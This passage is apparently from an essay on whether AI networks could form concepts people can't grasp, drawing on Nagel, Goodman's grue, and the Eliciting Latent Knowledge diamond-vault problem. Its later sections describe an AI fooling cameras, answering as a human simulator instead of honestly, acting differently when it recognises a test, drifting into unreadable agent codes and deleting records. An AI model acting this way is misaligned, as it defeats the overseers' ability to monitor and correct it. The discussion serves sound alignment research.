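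In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) argues that some facts may be permanently beyond human concepts because of how our minds are built. Bats perceive by sonar, and we can't form an adequate idea of what that is like for them. Martians trying to imagine human experience would be in the same position, and they would be wrong to conclude that our experience has no precise character.

Nagel's bat example doesn't transfer easily to networks, because it concerns experience from a particular point of view. He says a Martian without sight could still understand lightning as a physical event. A network's category is more like lightning in this respect, since researchers can measure when the network applies it and what effects this has.

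In later work, Nagel compares us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot grasp much that we can (Edward, 2009, *Nagel on Conceivability*). Other beings might likewise grasp things that we cannot. The analogy makes ungraspable concepts plausible in principle, but it doesn't show that any present network has one.

### Building a concept piece by piece

A person might understand every step of a network's computation and still have no idea what the network was doing. A network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, so people can build up any of its concepts from simpler ones. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds could work through Llama 3.1 8B by hand, though each word would take roughly eight billion multiplications, or about 2,500 years.

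Edward gives a more ordinary example. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as *king* and *move*, but cannot follow it, and tests suggest that the child never will. Edward uses this to defend Davidson, arguing that even if we could translate every truth into our language, we might never be able to understand some of the translations. The example also counts against the piecemeal reply, because someone can have all the parts of an idea and still be unable to put them together.

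People partly get round the limits of memory by treating a group of parts as one thing. A chess player sees a fork rather than a knight, two targets and the squares between them. This works when the parts form useful groups that someone can learn separately. If a category depends on 20 yes-or-no properties with no pattern, the only description is a table with 1,048,576 rows. Reading the table at one row every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about a year. With 40 properties, it would take about a million years.

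A network is unlikely to learn a category defined by an arbitrary table, because the rows it had seen wouldn't help it classify new ones. A concept has to work on new cases, so it must have some regularity. The best candidates for ungraspable concepts are categories that are regular enough for a network to learn from examples but whose shortest rule is too long for a person to grasp. A rule with a million separately chosen numbers would be short for a network with billions of weights.

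A concept can be hard to grasp even when its definition is short, because someone can know the definition and still be unable to use it. "Contains an odd number of ones" defines a category of digit strings in six words, but nobody can see at a glance whether a string of 200 digits belongs to it. Conversely, most people recognise their friends' faces but could not define what they recognise.

Cappelen and Dever describe an even more limited kind of access. People could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". They could then discuss gloobish things, but could identify one only when the machine was there. It would be better if "gloobish" meant the property itself and the machine only fixed which property that is. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can borrow a meaning from an AI system in this way, since deferring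 to someone may involve treating them as knowing more about the subject. Even if they can, the word alone would not let anyone sort new cases.

In mathematics, it is already possible to check a result without understanding it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a computer-checkable version of the proof. About ten thousand AI agents had worked on it. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify such results before they understand them. If so, mathematicians would be in much the same position as scientists who rely on what Boge calls functional concept proxies. But a proof can also be hard to follow because it is long, even if people could learn every concept in it.

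### Green, grue and honest answers

A strange category can be easy to grasp. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. If all emeralds were grue, those first examined later would be blue, but everyone expects them to be green.

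According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates that we can project onto new cases and those that we cannot. We can't rule out "grue" just because it mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" is also tied to a time, yet it can appear in good cosmology. Goodman's answer was that people have used "green" in many more past predictions than "grue". A network need not share this human habit, because its design and training determine how it extends a category beyond its training data.

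Grue-like categories therefore make it hard to identify a network's concepts, even when every candidate concept is easy to understand, because a description that fits every test so far may fail on inputs nobody has tried.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem with the same structure, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions and chooses a sequence that looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake. To predict that picture, the system would have to represent the tampering in some form, so the developers train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

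The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. It might become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates the system's own representation into human terms. If the system records what is at every point in space, for example, a direct translator could search those points for the diamond and then answer "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". Or the reporter might become a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give correct answers throughout training, just as every emerald examined before the cutoff date is both green and grue. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

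Penalising complicated reporters could discourage human simulators, which need a model of how people think. But if the AI system's own model is very large, translating it could be even more complicated. For example, a system that represents the world as atoms or fields would need a long rule to identify a diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which people might not recognise the system's categories as abstractions at all.

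How much a network's concepts differ from human ones may depend on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems will probably keep fairly human categories for dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog. It predicts more unfamiliar concepts in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people also keep replacing their own concepts.

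People could benefit from a good translator without understanding the system's categories. An answer such as "No, the diamond is gone" would be enough. But it is hard to know whether the reporter is translating. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training method can guarantee an honest system if the feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about weather reports that record rain, wind and temperature but not sunshine. They can reward correct answers about the recorded measurements but can't check answers about sunshine. A system that gives its own best guess can therefore earn the same reward as one that says what the evaluators would accept as true.

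The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal activity, though researchers using those methods have to deal directly with unfamiliar categories.

### Watching for behaviour without a name

Developers test and monitor models for dangers that people have named, such as deception, power seeking and deliberate underperformance. Pierucci and colleagues accept that these categories are indispensable but doubt that they cover everything that could cause harmful behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes records whenever it encounters a particular combination of available tools, remaining time, uncertainty and recent human attention. A probe trained on examples of lying might miss this, because the agent need not represent the situation as one that calls for a lie. Testers who had not thought of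 the combination would probably not try it.

One proposal is to monitor such a representation, and if necessary suppress it, before anyone can interpret it. This could work for a representation that someone has already linked to harm. Flagging all activity that people can't explain would be less useful, because most of it is probably harmless. It would be more practical if few single units are unreadable, as the 2026 neuron audits suggest, but a dangerous pattern could still be spread over many readable units.

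The problem could grow when developers train AI agents to work together. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly for their task but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when the reward depended only on the task. These results show that rewarding agents for success is not enough to keep their communication readable. They are not evidence of concepts that people can't grasp, because an unreadable code can carry ordinary concepts.

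The opposing view is that overseers can judge behaviour by its effects. If an agent empties a bank account, the bank can recognise the theft without knowing which internal category led to it. People can usually describe the harm they want to prevent, such as injury or loss, even if its cause is unfamiliar. This is a good reason not to make safety depend on understanding every concept in a model, and it suggests that some unnamed categories will matter only to researchers.

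But overseers have to be able to see the effects. In the vault example, the camera shows a diamond whether or not it is there. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might fool them all. Tests before release are also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Pierucci and colleagues describe a study in which models sometimes took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

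Judging by effects works best when someone independent can quickly measure the outcome and reverse it. For example, a bank can refund a mistaken payment the next day. Judging by effects is much less reassuring when an agent controls the records auditors would use to discover the mistake.
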